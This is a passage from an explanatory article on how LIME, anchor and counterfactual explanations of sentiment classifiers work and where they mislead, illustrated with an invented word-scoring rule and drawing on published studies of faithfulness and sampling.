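# Prototype, anchor and counterfactual explanations of sentiment classifiers: how they work and where they mislead

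## What there is to explain in a sentiment classifier's decision

A sentiment classifier is a computer model that labels a text, usually a review, as positive or negative. Most classifiers first compute a number, such as the probability that the review is positive, and then turn it into a label using a cut-off. The more accurate models contain hundreds of millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was labelled positive. Anchors, counterfactuals and prototypes are three ways of explaining such a label. An anchor is a set of words that is enough to produce the label, a counterfactual is an edited text that receives the opposite label, and a prototype is a known example that the text resembles.

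The oldest learned classifiers count words, ignoring their order, and give each word a weight set in training. Recurrent networks process the words in order and carry a running summary from one to the next, so "not" can alter the effect of the "good" that follows. Transformers relate every word in the text to every other. BERT, a widely used transformer, is trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on labelled reviews, a second stage called fine-tuning. A prompted language model needs no labelled reviews because the user asks it for the label. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracies of about 82% for word counts, 90–93% for recurrent networks, 94–97% for transformers and 97–98% for large language models, though the word-count figure comes from a much smaller set of reviews than the others. Prompted models have not displaced the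 older kinds. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model on sentiment in those languages, while *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models did best on Turkish texts with three possible labels.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

*Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) tested a very simple classifier. Two graduate students each listed words that mark good and bad film reviews, and the classifier counted the listed words in each review. One student's list had "moving" among the positive words and "slow" among the negative ones. On 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, the two lists were right 58% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positive and negative counts were tied on 75% and 39% of the reviews, largely because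 many reviews contained none of the listed words. With weights learned for 16,165 words, the best model reached 82.9%.

The scoring rule below is an invented classifier of the same family as the students' lists. It adds up points for the words in a review:

| Word | good | moving | clever | warm | slow | dull | any other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

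The classifier labels a review positive if its total is above 0, and negative otherwise. The review to explain is "A good film, moving but slow". Its total is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the label is positive.

The rule classifies film reviews poorly. "Not a good film" scores 2 and is labeled positive, while "An unforgettable masterpiece" scores 0 and is labeled negative. But anyone can work out the rule's label for any text, and so can check whether an explanation of that label is true. This kind of check is mostly infeasible for a trained network.

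### Why nobody can draw the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the texts it labels positive from those it labels negative. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is the set of inputs at which two classes are equally probable and no other class is more probable. If the inputs were pairs of numbers, this set would typically be a line. But no word lies halfway between "slow" and "dull", and there may be no text to which a given classifier assigns exactly even odds.

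Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, avoid this problem by defining the boundary as a partition of all possible texts by label. The local boundary around one text is the set of labelled texts within a chosen distance of it. They had the correct labels in mind, but the definition also works with a model's labels. Distance is harder to define, and they did not settle on a formula for it but relied on experts to judge which edits were small. Someone else might call one of their film review edits large. It keeps the review's opening and overall shape, but changes a promising premise to a perfect one and a failure to connect with the audience to a deep connection, which turns a negative review into a positive one.

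The scoring rule's whole boundary runs between a total of 0 and a total of 1. A network's boundary can't be described so briefly, and there are far too many possible texts to list the label of each one. Liang and colleagues give the vocabulary of Qwen-3, a language model, as 151,936 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 10³¹ strings of six tokens and about 10⁵¹⁸ strings of a hundred. They call it computationally infeasible to construct the boundary of a large language model, though their reason is the number of texts that such a model can generate. A sentiment classifier has only two possible outputs, so the obstacle there is the number of possible inputs.

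Most of those texts are also gibberish. Deletion alone makes 64 versions of the example review, counting the original and the empty text, and these include "A but slow" and "good but". A classifier labels every one of them, although it was trained on reviews that people wrote. In *Double Trouble* (2021), a classifier that was right on 87.83% of the sentences in SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, lost 3.52 points of accuracy when one word was missing and 16.38 points when about half of the words were missing. Not all of that loss reflects a flaw in the classifier, since half a sentence may no longer contain the writer's opinion. Still, a map of the boundary would consist mainly of regions that no reader cares about and where there is little reason to trust the labels.

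### Kinds of explanation, and two tests of them

Since the whole boundary is out of reach, most methods explain only part of it. A global explanation accounts for a classifier's labels on all texts, as the table of points does for the scoring rule. A local explanation accounts for one label and holds only for similar texts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that an explanation that holds locally may not hold globally, because a word that matters in one review may hardly matter across the rest, and vice versa. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) argues for local explanations on the grounds that rule systems a person could follow on every input rarely suit text, which has too many possible features, and that a simple imitation of a complex model will mislead people wherever the two differ.

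Explanations can also be either post-hoc or built into the classifier. To produce a post-hoc explanation, someone feeds texts to a finished classifier and studies the outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead built a self-explaining model for film reviews. It gives each text the label of its nearest prototype, so the comparison shown to the reader is also the one that produces the label. They cite computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations are approximations and can misrepresent the real computation. That is a fair worry, but it doesn't show that self-explaining models are safe. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the weights with which many networks combine words. Some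 researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

Such a test should look for faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the classifier computes or how it behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. For the example review, "the writer liked the film on the whole" is plausible but unfaithful, because the scoring rule contains nothing about writers or their overall opinions. "The points for 'good' and 'moving' outweigh the point against 'slow'" is faithful. Nobody can compare an explanation with a real network's computation so directly, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that measures of faithfulness should not involve people's judgement of an explanation's quality. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees. Any explanation much simpler than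 the model leaves something out, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict pass mark.

Simulatability is a different property, which measures how well a person can predict a classifier's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal distinguish forward simulation, in which people predict the label of a new text, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see a text with its label and an explanation and then predict the label of an altered version. In either test, someone who ignores the explanation and just judges the text will agree with an accurate classifier most of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they used language models in place of human readers. On IMDB film reviews, the models gave the true label nearly 100% of the time, with or without an explanation. The informative test items are therefore those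 on which the classifier is wrong. "Not a good film" is such an item for the scoring rule, because people will predict negative unless they know that the rule labels it positive.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the classifier at the right moments and do better at their work, but they would learn nothing about how it reaches its labels.

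### LIME and the range of its weights

Post-hoc methods usually probe a classifier with altered copies of the text, drawn according to a rule called the perturbation distribution. One distribution might delete words at random, and another might swap them for similar words. Hase and Bansal note that this choice determines what counts as "local". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that give each input feature a share of the credit for an output. They list the perturbation distribution among the assumptions that researchers should report with their results, and conclude that no method in this family is free of such assumptions.

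LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, belongs to that family, and anchors grew out of its shortcomings. Its name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations; "model-agnostic" means that it needs only the classifier's outputs and can therefore work with any classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what its standard software does with a text of *d* distinct words:

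1. It picks a number between 1 and *d* at random, deletes that many words, also at random, and repeats this until it has 5,000 shortened copies.
2. It runs each copy through the classifier and records the output *y*, normally a probability.
3. It gives each copy an importance π, which falls as more words go missing. For a text of six words, a copy that lacks one word has an importance of about 0.94, and a copy that lacks five has about 0.06.
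4. It looks for the word weights β that make the sum of π(*y* − β·*z*)² over all copies as small as possible, where *z* records with ones and zeros which words are still there. (There is also an intercept and a small penalty on large weights.)

The reader sees the words with the largest weights. In the 2016 paper, the method exposed a flaw in a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

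If LIME receives the scoring rule's totals as its *y*, it returns the rule's points, up to the slight effect of the penalty: +2 for "good", +2 for "moving", −1 for "slow" and 0 for "a", "film" and "but". This happens because the total is already a weighted sum of the words present. Mardaoui and Garreau proved a similar result for linear models in general, showing that a word's LIME weight is close to the model's weight multiplied by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text. However, the importance in step 3 depends on a setting, the bandwidth, that nobody has a principled way to choose. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the weight of the word "came" went from negative to positive as the bandwidth grew.

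More recent work on LIME has focused on how the altered copies are made. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that deleting words leaves strings like "movie bad", so they have a language model fill the gaps to make every copy fluent. On 50 film-review sentences, their version scored 0.681 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, 34% better than the original LIME. But the score measures agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important, so it is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense rather than of faithfulness.

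Fluent copies do not solve the problem that led LIME's inventors to propose anchors. In their 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show LIME explanations for two labels from a recurrent network. In a sentence that contains "not bad", the word "not" has a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to count as positive there too. Each explanation is accurate for its own sentence, but the weights do not show which other texts they apply to, a defect that Ribeiro and colleagues call unclear coverage. In 2016 they had conceded that a classifier may be too irregular, even for texts close to the one being explained, for any set of weights to describe it well, and had suggested showing readers an estimate of the fit. That estimate would warn readers about a bad explanation, but it would not show which other texts a good one applies to.

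The scoring rule gives "not" a weight of zero, so it cannot reproduce that example, but the same difficulty arises in another form. Suppose a reader has seen the LIME weights for "A good film, moving but slow" and then reads "A good cast in a dull film". The only familiar word with a nonzero weight is "good", at +2, which suggests a positive label. But "dull" has a weight of −3, so the total is −1 and the label is negative. The LIME weights were all correct, but the reader could not have known from them that "dull" also has a weight.

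Anchors, counterfactuals and prototypes explain a decision without listing weights. For "A good film, moving but slow", an anchor would be a set of words from the review that almost always keeps the label positive when the other words change in permitted ways. A counterfactual would be an edited version of the review, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier labels negative. A prototype would be a similar review already known to be positive.

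## Anchors: explaining a label by the words that suffice for it

Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors for simulatability, meaning that a reader can predict the classifier's output. Above all, they wanted to keep readers from making confident but wrong predictions, even if readers often have to answer "I don't know". Anchors help with this because readers can see when one applies. A text that contains all of an anchor's words will almost always get the stated label, but if any of the words is missing, the anchor doesn't tell the reader which label to expect.

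In the "not bad" example, where LIME's weight for "not" misleads readers about "not good", the anchor is {not, bad} for the positive sentence and {not, good} for the negative one. Someone who has seen only the first anchor will notice that "not good" lacks "bad" and make no prediction. A rule can require both words to be present, which a list of separate weights cannot express. Readers also don't have to add up weights or judge whether a new text is similar enough to the old one. In the 2018 user study, people generally predicted more accurately with anchors than with LIME, though none of the tasks involved reviews.

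### Precision and coverage

The phrase "almost always" only has a meaning relative to a perturbation distribution. Call the text *x*, the classifier *f* and the perturbation distribution D. For a set of words A from the text, D(·|A) is the distribution of altered copies that keep every word in A. The two quantities that matter are:

- prec(A), the precision: the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for a copy *z* drawn from D(·|A)
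- cov(A), the coverage: the probability that a copy *z* drawn from D contains all the words in A

A set of words is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ. The whole text always passes, since it leaves nothing to alter, but a rule that demands every word of a review applies to hardly any other text. The method therefore looks for the anchor with the largest coverage. It can't compute precision exactly for an arbitrary classifier, only estimate it from a sample of copies, so the problem becomes:

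maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

With τ = 0.95, up to 5% of the copies that contain the anchor may receive the other label. With δ = 0.05, there is also a chance of up to 5% that the true precision is below 0.95 and the sample overstated it by chance.

Coverage is easy to misread because it has two definitions. In the 2018 definition, it is the share of altered copies that contain the anchor, whereas Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, define it as the share of documents in a corpus that contain the anchor. A word that survives in half of the altered copies may occur in half of all real reviews or in one out of a thousand. Someone deciding how widely a rule applies needs the share of real reviews.

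### How the search works

A six-word review has 63 non-empty sets of words, and a review of a hundred different words has about 10³⁰. Testing them all is out of the question for most reviews, and every test costs many runs of the classifier. The search builds rules up one word at a time instead:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every copy.
2. It extends the rule by each word of the text in turn, which gives one candidate per word.
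3. It draws altered copies that keep a candidate's words, runs the classifier on them and records how often the label stays the same.
4. It keeps the B candidates with the highest estimated precision. This group is the beam.
5. It accepts a candidate as an anchor if the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ, and remembers the accepted anchor with the largest coverage.
6. It extends every candidate in the beam by one more word and repeats steps 3 to 5. It drops any extension whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far, and stops when no extensions remain.

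In step 3, drawing the same number of copies for every candidate would waste copies on weak candidates and provide too few to distinguish candidates with similar precision. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, or "arm". A pull draws one altered copy and returns 1 if the classifier keeps the label and 0 otherwise, so the arm's average return is the candidate's precision. The gambler wants to identify the best arm with as few pulls as possible.

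For this they use KL-LUCB, an algorithm published by Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan in 2013. It computes upper and lower bounds on each candidate's precision using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a supposed precision fits the results so far. The bounds tighten as the sample grows. At each step, the algorithm draws one copy for the candidate with the highest average and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound, because that comparison is the most uncertain. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is then within ε of the best one's. A version of the algorithm picks the best B candidates instead of just one.

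The test against τ is separate. If τ lies between a candidate's two bounds, the search draws more copies until τ falls outside them. A candidate with a true precision of exactly 0.95 would keep the label on 59 copies in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. So even a candidate that keeps the label on every copy needs about 60 copies before the sample can rule out a precision below 0.95 at δ = 0.05, and more once the bounds allow for the number of candidates.

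A simpler greedy search would keep only the best candidate from each round. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer beam search because a greedy search can't undo a bad choice and stops at the first anchor it finds, even if its coverage is small. Their settings are τ = 0.95, B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Because ε only affects which candidates survive a round, a loose value can make the anchor longer but doesn't relax the final test. They report running times from a few seconds to a few minutes, and leave open how sensitive the results are to these settings.

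One anchor describes only a small part of a classifier's behaviour. To give a wider view, the 2018 paper adds a procedure that picks a few anchors that together apply to as many real examples as possible. In a dataset of released prisoners, the average anchor applied to 4.8% of the cases, while ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. There is no equivalent figure for reviews.

### Drawing the altered copies

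In the 2018 paper, the sampler makes copies of a sentence by replacing words outside the candidate anchor with random words of the same part of speech. It favours words with similar meanings, so "movie" might become "film". The copies read coherently and are as long as the original.

When Lopardo and colleagues examined the released code in February 2023, it replaced free words with the placeholder "UNK" (short for "unknown") by default and did not offer the similar-word replacement described in the original paper. For each free word, the code first drew how many of the copies to change and then picked those copies at random. They proved that this is equivalent to replacing each free word in each copy independently with probability one half. Users could have BERT fill the gaps instead, but this took ten times as long and gave longer anchors on a sample of 50 restaurant reviews.

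Alibi, a software library from the company Seldon that builds on this code, offers three ways to replace words. Seldon's *anchor text*, the reference page for the method, listed "unknown" as the default in October 2025, with a replacement probability of 0.5, and the library's source code makes the same two-stage draw. Seldon's *text samplers* describes a second option, which substitutes similar words with the same part of speech and is the closest of the three to the 2018 paper. The third option uses a language model to propose the new words. According to Seldon's *language model text sampler*, the model can fill all the gaps at once or one after another. Filling them one after another is slower but lets each new word fit the ones before it.

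A user who keeps the default settings will therefore explain a classifier by its labels on strings like "a visually flashy but UNK opaque UNK emotionally vapid UNK in UNK and mystification", which comes from Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*. For a classifier that counts words, replacing a word with UNK is equivalent to deleting it, because UNK occurred in no training text and has no weight. This isn't true for a transformer, which processes UNK along with the other words.

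### The example review under deletion

The scoring rule gives unlisted words no points, so replacing a word with "UNK" has the same effect on the total as deleting it. In "A good film, moving but slow", only "good", "moving" and "slow" have points. If each free word is replaced with probability 1/2, the eight combinations of these three words being present or missing are equally likely. The label is positive in six of them and negative in the two where both "good" and "moving" are missing.

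| Words kept in every copy | Combinations that stay positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| slow | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| good | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| moving | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

Keeping "a", "film" or "but" also leaves the precision at 0.75. One word is therefore enough, and the search ends after the first round because any two-word rule has a coverage of only 0.25. It returns either {good} or {moving}, which are tied. "Slow" has a negative weight in LIME but makes no difference here, because the total stays above 0 with or without it as long as "good" or "moving" survives.

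The precision of 1 applies only to shortened versions of this one review. None of them can contain "dull", so a reader who uses the anchor {good} on "A good cast in a dull film" will still be wrong.

Some reviews need a longer anchor. "A moving, clever but dull film" scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so it is only just positive. The empty rule has a precision of 0.5, {dull} has 0.25, and {moving} and {clever} each have 0.75, so no single word meets the precision threshold. In the second round, {moving, clever} reaches 1, because the total is 1 with "dull" and 4 without it. Ribeiro and colleagues expect long anchors for texts close to the decision boundary. In one of their examples, a classifier made a prediction about a person's income with a probability of 0.57, and the anchor needed nine conditions. They concede that such a rule shows little except that the case is borderline, and that LIME may be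 more useful there.

Ribeiro and colleagues also discuss anchors that contradict each other. They consider such conflicts unlikely because each anchor has to be so precise, but if one did occur, they would alert the user and perhaps raise τ. The review "A good film but dull" scores −1, and its anchor for the negative label is {dull}, with a precision of 1. Both {good} and {dull} apply to "A good cast in a dull film", and they predict opposite labels. Raising τ would not resolve this conflict, because both anchors already have a precision of 1.

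At the other extreme, an anchor may contain no words. "A slow, dull film" scores −4, and every shortened version scores 0 or less, so all are labelled negative and the empty rule has a precision of 1. According to Alibi's guide to the method, an empty anchor indicates that no particular features are necessary for the prediction. That is correct for the shortened copies, since the scoring rule labels even an empty text negative. But the empty anchor doesn't show that "slow" and "dull" lower the score.

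### What the method gets right on simple classifiers

*A Sea of Words* similarly tests anchors on classifiers whose workings are known in advance. Lopardo and colleagues analyse an exhaustive version of the method, which considers every possible set of words and discards those with a precision below τ. It then keeps the shortest remaining sets, picks the one with the highest precision, and breaks any tie at random. Preferring short anchors still serves the original aim of maximising coverage, because Lopardo and Garreau (2022) point out in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* that the two are equivalent under this sampler. The sampler flips a fair coin for each word, so an anchor of *k* words has a coverage of (1/2)^*k*.

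Lopardo and colleagues prove that a word the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor. Fixing such a word cannot change the precision, so removing it gives a shorter anchor that is just as precise. The released code, however, sometimes includes ignored words. In 100 runs on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" appeared in four of the anchors. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the approximate search is the cause.

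The second result concerns classifiers that label a review positive if it contains every word on a short list. The exhaustive version returns exactly that list, as long as none of the words occurs more than four times in the review. If the classifier instead accepts either "good" or the pair "not" and "bad", and a review contains all three words, the anchor is {good}. Lopardo and Garreau ran LIME on the same classifier, and it gave all three words a positive weight. The anchor is correct and shorter, but it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" would also have been enough.

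The most general theorem covers linear classifiers, which add up word weights. Lopardo and colleagues assume TF-IDF, a common refinement in which each occurrence of a word counts for more if the word is rare. Each occurrence of word *j* is multiplied by the word's inverse document frequency, *v*_j = log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of texts in the corpus and N_j is the number that contain the word. The classifier labels a review positive if λ₀ + Σ λ_j *v*_j *m*_j is above 0, where λ_j is the learned weight of word *j*, *m*_j is how often it occurs in the review and λ₀ is a constant. According to the theorem, the anchor is built by adding words in descending order of λ_j *v*_j until the precision is high enough.

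The reason is that every free word in an altered copy is a coin toss, and a sum of many coin tosses roughly follows a normal distribution. If the anchor fixes *a*_j occurrences of word *j*, the total has:

- mean μ = λ₀ + ½ Σ λ_j *v*_j (*m*_j + *a*_j)
- variance σ² = ¼ Σ (λ_j *v*_j)² (*m*_j − *a*_j)

The precision is the chance that this total is above 0, which is about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing a word with a positive weight raises the mean μ and reduces the variance σ², and the word with the largest positive weight changes both the most. The anchor excludes words with negative weights, because keeping one in every copy can only lower the totals.

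We can quickly check the formula on the scoring rule by setting every *v* to 1 and leaving out the words without points. For the example review, the formula gives a precision of 0.84 for the empty rule, 0.76 for {slow} and 0.99 for {good}. The true values are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The order is nearly right even with only three coin tosses, which is better than the theorem guarantees. Its bound on the error is at best 7.15/√*d* for a text of *d* distinct words, which exceeds 1 and so doesn't constrain the error for any text with fewer than 52 distinct words. Lopardo and colleagues also found a much closer fit in their simulations than the bound requires.

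They then ran the released code on trained linear classifiers with accuracies of 85–88% and compared each anchor with the words that the theorem predicts. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. It averaged 0.69 on short restaurant reviews, but only 0.35 on Yelp reviews and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. For reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 0.75, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively. When a classifier is very confident, many different anchors pass the test, and the released code picks among them more or less at random, whereas the exhaustive version would take the most precise. The theorem therefore predicts anchors well when the classifier is less certain, but poorly when it is very confident, at least on long reviews.

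Lopardo and colleagues tested the pattern on neural networks but did not prove it. They replaced the weight λ_j with the derivative of the network's output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in how much a word counts. On networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the anchors' overlap with the predicted words ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 over all reviews, and from 0.68 to 0.83 over those with a probability below 0.75. They conjecture that the pattern holds for any differentiable classifier. However, the networks received TF-IDF values, which contain no information about word order, so the result may not carry over to transformers.

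### Faster searches and richer rules

Anchors are slow to compute. In Lopardo and Garreau's comparison, which used simple linear classifiers on IMDB reviews, anchors took 34 seconds per review on average, while LIME took 0.73 seconds. A large language model takes far longer to label each altered copy of a review, and users who access the model through a paid service pay for every copy.

*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) saves time by reusing intermediate rules from earlier explanations. While explaining a review, it stores a rule that has reached a precision of about 0.8 but not yet 0.95. For a new review, it finds the most similar review in memory. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each word of the stored rule with the closest word in the new review. For example, a rule containing "best", from a sentence about the best movie the writer had ever seen, could become a rule containing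 "nice" for a sentence about a helpful man. The usual search then starts from that rule instead of the empty one and adds words until the precision reaches 0.95. If nothing in memory is similar enough, the system runs the ordinary search and stores a new intermediate rule.

They tested this on 2,100 short film reviews. With Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as the classifier, the average time per review fell from 513 to 59 seconds, and they drew 87% fewer altered copies. With a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that needs much less computation, the average fell only from 32 to 19 seconds. On another set of film-review sentences, with the smaller language model Gemma 2, it fell from 270 to 59 seconds. With either language model, even the faster version takes about a minute per review, which is too slow for someone who wants an explanation while reading.

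The speedup lowers the quality of the rules. With Llama 3, the average anchor grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, while precision hardly changed. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored reviews that are not similar enough to the new one, so the borrowed rule starts with unhelpful words and the search has to add others. A review's anchor also depends on which reviews the system explained earlier.

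In these experiments, Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6, which they describe as the method's default, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under their formula, the search with δ = 0.6 accepts a rule once there is a 40% probability that its precision reaches 0.95. They ran the old and new searches with the same value, so the comparison between them is fair. But requiring a 95% probability would take more copies, so the times at the 2018 settings would probably be longer.

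Other researchers have changed what a rule can mention. Yu and colleagues describe two such projects from their own group. ConLUX (2024) builds explanations from recognisable concepts instead of individual words, and ReX (2025) adds information about time, for decisions that depend on a changing history of inputs. Delaunay and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a rule could also require a word to be absent. For the scoring rule, "contains 'good' and does not contain 'dull'" would no longer apply to "A good cast in a dull film". But deleting words from "A good film, moving but slow" never produces a copy that contains "dull", so a search that relied on such copies could not find that condition.

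## Counterfactuals: explaining a label by a change that reverses it

The anchor {good} shows that "A good film, moving but slow" stays positive no matter how many of its other words are removed, but it doesn't show what would make the review negative. A counterfactual such as "A dull film, moving but slow" shows that. The scoring rule gives this version a total of −2, so changing "good" to "dull" is enough to reverse the label.

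Supporters of counterfactuals start from how people explain things to each other. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) draws on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation. According to this research, someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else, and the right answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. The paper's example is a quiz question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is the drawer. The words "not in use" explain why it isn't the bed, and "clean" explains why it isn't the laundry hamper. Editing these words changes the answer. Deleting "not" makes it the bed, and changing "clean" to "dirty" makes it the hamper. A sentiment classifier with two labels leaves only one alternative, so asking why a review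 is positive always means asking why it is positive rather than negative.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a counterfactual explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns what income would have been enough, and the lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Simple local models such as LIME's have to trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of inputs they cover. A counterfactual avoids this trade-off because it makes a claim about only two inputs, the original and the altered one.

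Wachter and colleagues take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. On one account, a person knows that something is true only if they would not believe it in the closest possible world where it is false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that a fact helps to explain a belief if the belief would disappear were the fact different. For a classifier, the belief is the label and the fact is some feature of the text. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a different one in future. People who write reviews seldom need a different label, so for sentiment classifiers the main use is understanding.

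A counterfactual is also easy to check. Running the classifier on the edited review shows whether the label changes, while estimating an anchor's precision takes many altered copies. But this check only confirms that the edit changes the label, and confirming that no smaller edit would do the same is much harder.

### The definition and the usual measures

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, state the task as an optimisation problem. Given a text *x*, a classifier *f* and a different label *y*′, find the text *x*′ that solves:

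minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *d* is a measure of distance between texts. Without it, any negative review of any film would explain why this review is positive. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, add two conditions. The new text must be of the same kind as the original, such as a film review, and the classifier's probability for the new label must exceed a threshold that the user chooses. A high threshold rules out edits that only just cross the decision boundary. (Some researchers use the word differently. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change one attribute in the numbers that represent a text and never produce an edited text.)

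Validity means that the classifier gives the edited text the other label. The usual measure over many texts is the flip rate, which Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, write as (1/N) Σ I(*f*(*x*_i) ≠ *f*(*x*_i′)), where I is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they don't. They also define a softer version, the average fall in the probability of the original label, which gives some credit to edits that almost change the label.

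Most researchers measure minimality by the Levenshtein distance, the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the number of words in the original allows comparisons between short and long texts. "A dull film, moving but slow" differs from the original in one word out of six, so its normalised distance is 0.17. McAleese and Keane report one minus the normalised distance, so a higher number means a smaller edit. Counting words treats replacing "good" with "fine" the same as replacing "good" with "dull", so Gilo and Markovitch also try the distance between vectors that represent the texts' meanings and the distance between their grammatical structures. None of these measures shows how much larger an edit is than the smallest one that would have worked, because nobody knows the smallest one for a trained network.

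Plausibility is how natural the edited text is. Ross and colleagues mask each word in turn and measure how badly a language model predicts it. They divide the result for the edited text by the result for the original, so a ratio near 1 means the two are about equally natural. McAleese and Keane use perplexity, a related score from the language model GPT-2, where lower is better. Gilo and Markovitch also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a text was a film review. Fifty original sentences averaged 3.66 and their counterfactuals averaged 3.33. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of fifty could easily miss a real difference of that size.

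### Counterfactuals for the example review

| Edited review | Words changed | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film, moving but slow | 1 replaced | −2 | negative |
| A good film, dull but slow | 1 replaced | −2 | negative |
| A good film, moving but dull | 1 replaced | 1 | positive |
| A film, moving but slow | 1 deleted | 1 | positive |
| A film, but slow | 2 deleted | −1 | negative |

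Replacing either "good" or "moving" with "dull" reverses the label, and no smaller edit is possible. A few other one-word edits also work. If the search can only delete words, it must delete both "good" and "moving", because each is an anchor on its own.

The deleted version shows that "minimal" can mean two things. Ross and colleagues describe a strict standard under which an edit is minimal if no part of it would change the label by itself. "A film, but slow" meets this standard, since deleting only "good" or only "moving" leaves a total of 1. But it doesn't use the fewest edits, because it takes two deletions where one replacement would be enough. "A dull film, long but slow" fails the strict standard because the change to "dull" reverses the label without the change from "moving" to "long".

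A counterfactual can reverse the label without changing what the review means. "A fine film, touching but slow" expresses the same opinion as the original, but the scoring rule gives it −1 and labels it negative. This is an adversarial example, a small edit that changes a classifier's label but not the correct label. People usually look for adversarial examples to expose errors, and Wachter and colleagues note that much the same techniques can produce counterfactuals. Ross and colleagues explain that a counterfactual only has to change the classifier's label, whether or not the new label is correct. This edit is informative because it shows that the rule has no points for "fine" or "touching".

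### Deleting words until the label changes

Wachter and colleagues describe an early method by David Martens and Foster Provost, who removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". The simplest search of this kind deletes each word alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops as soon as the label changes. On the example review, none of the six single-word deletions changes the label, and of the 15 possible pairs, only deleting "good" and "moving" does. The search therefore runs the classifier at most 21 times.

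As in the search for anchors, a long review has too many groups of words to try them all. A faster method is to delete the word whose removal lowers the score the most, and repeat until the label changes. This always finds the smallest set of deletions for a classifier that adds up points, but it may not for a network, where deleting one word can alter the effect of another.

Deletion can't reverse some labels. "A slow, dull film", whose anchor was empty, stays negative whichever words are deleted, so neither the anchor nor deletion shows which word is responsible. Replacement is more informative, because "A slow, good film" scores 1. Every one-word counterfactual of this review replaces "dull", since the review stays negative whatever happens to "slow" alone.

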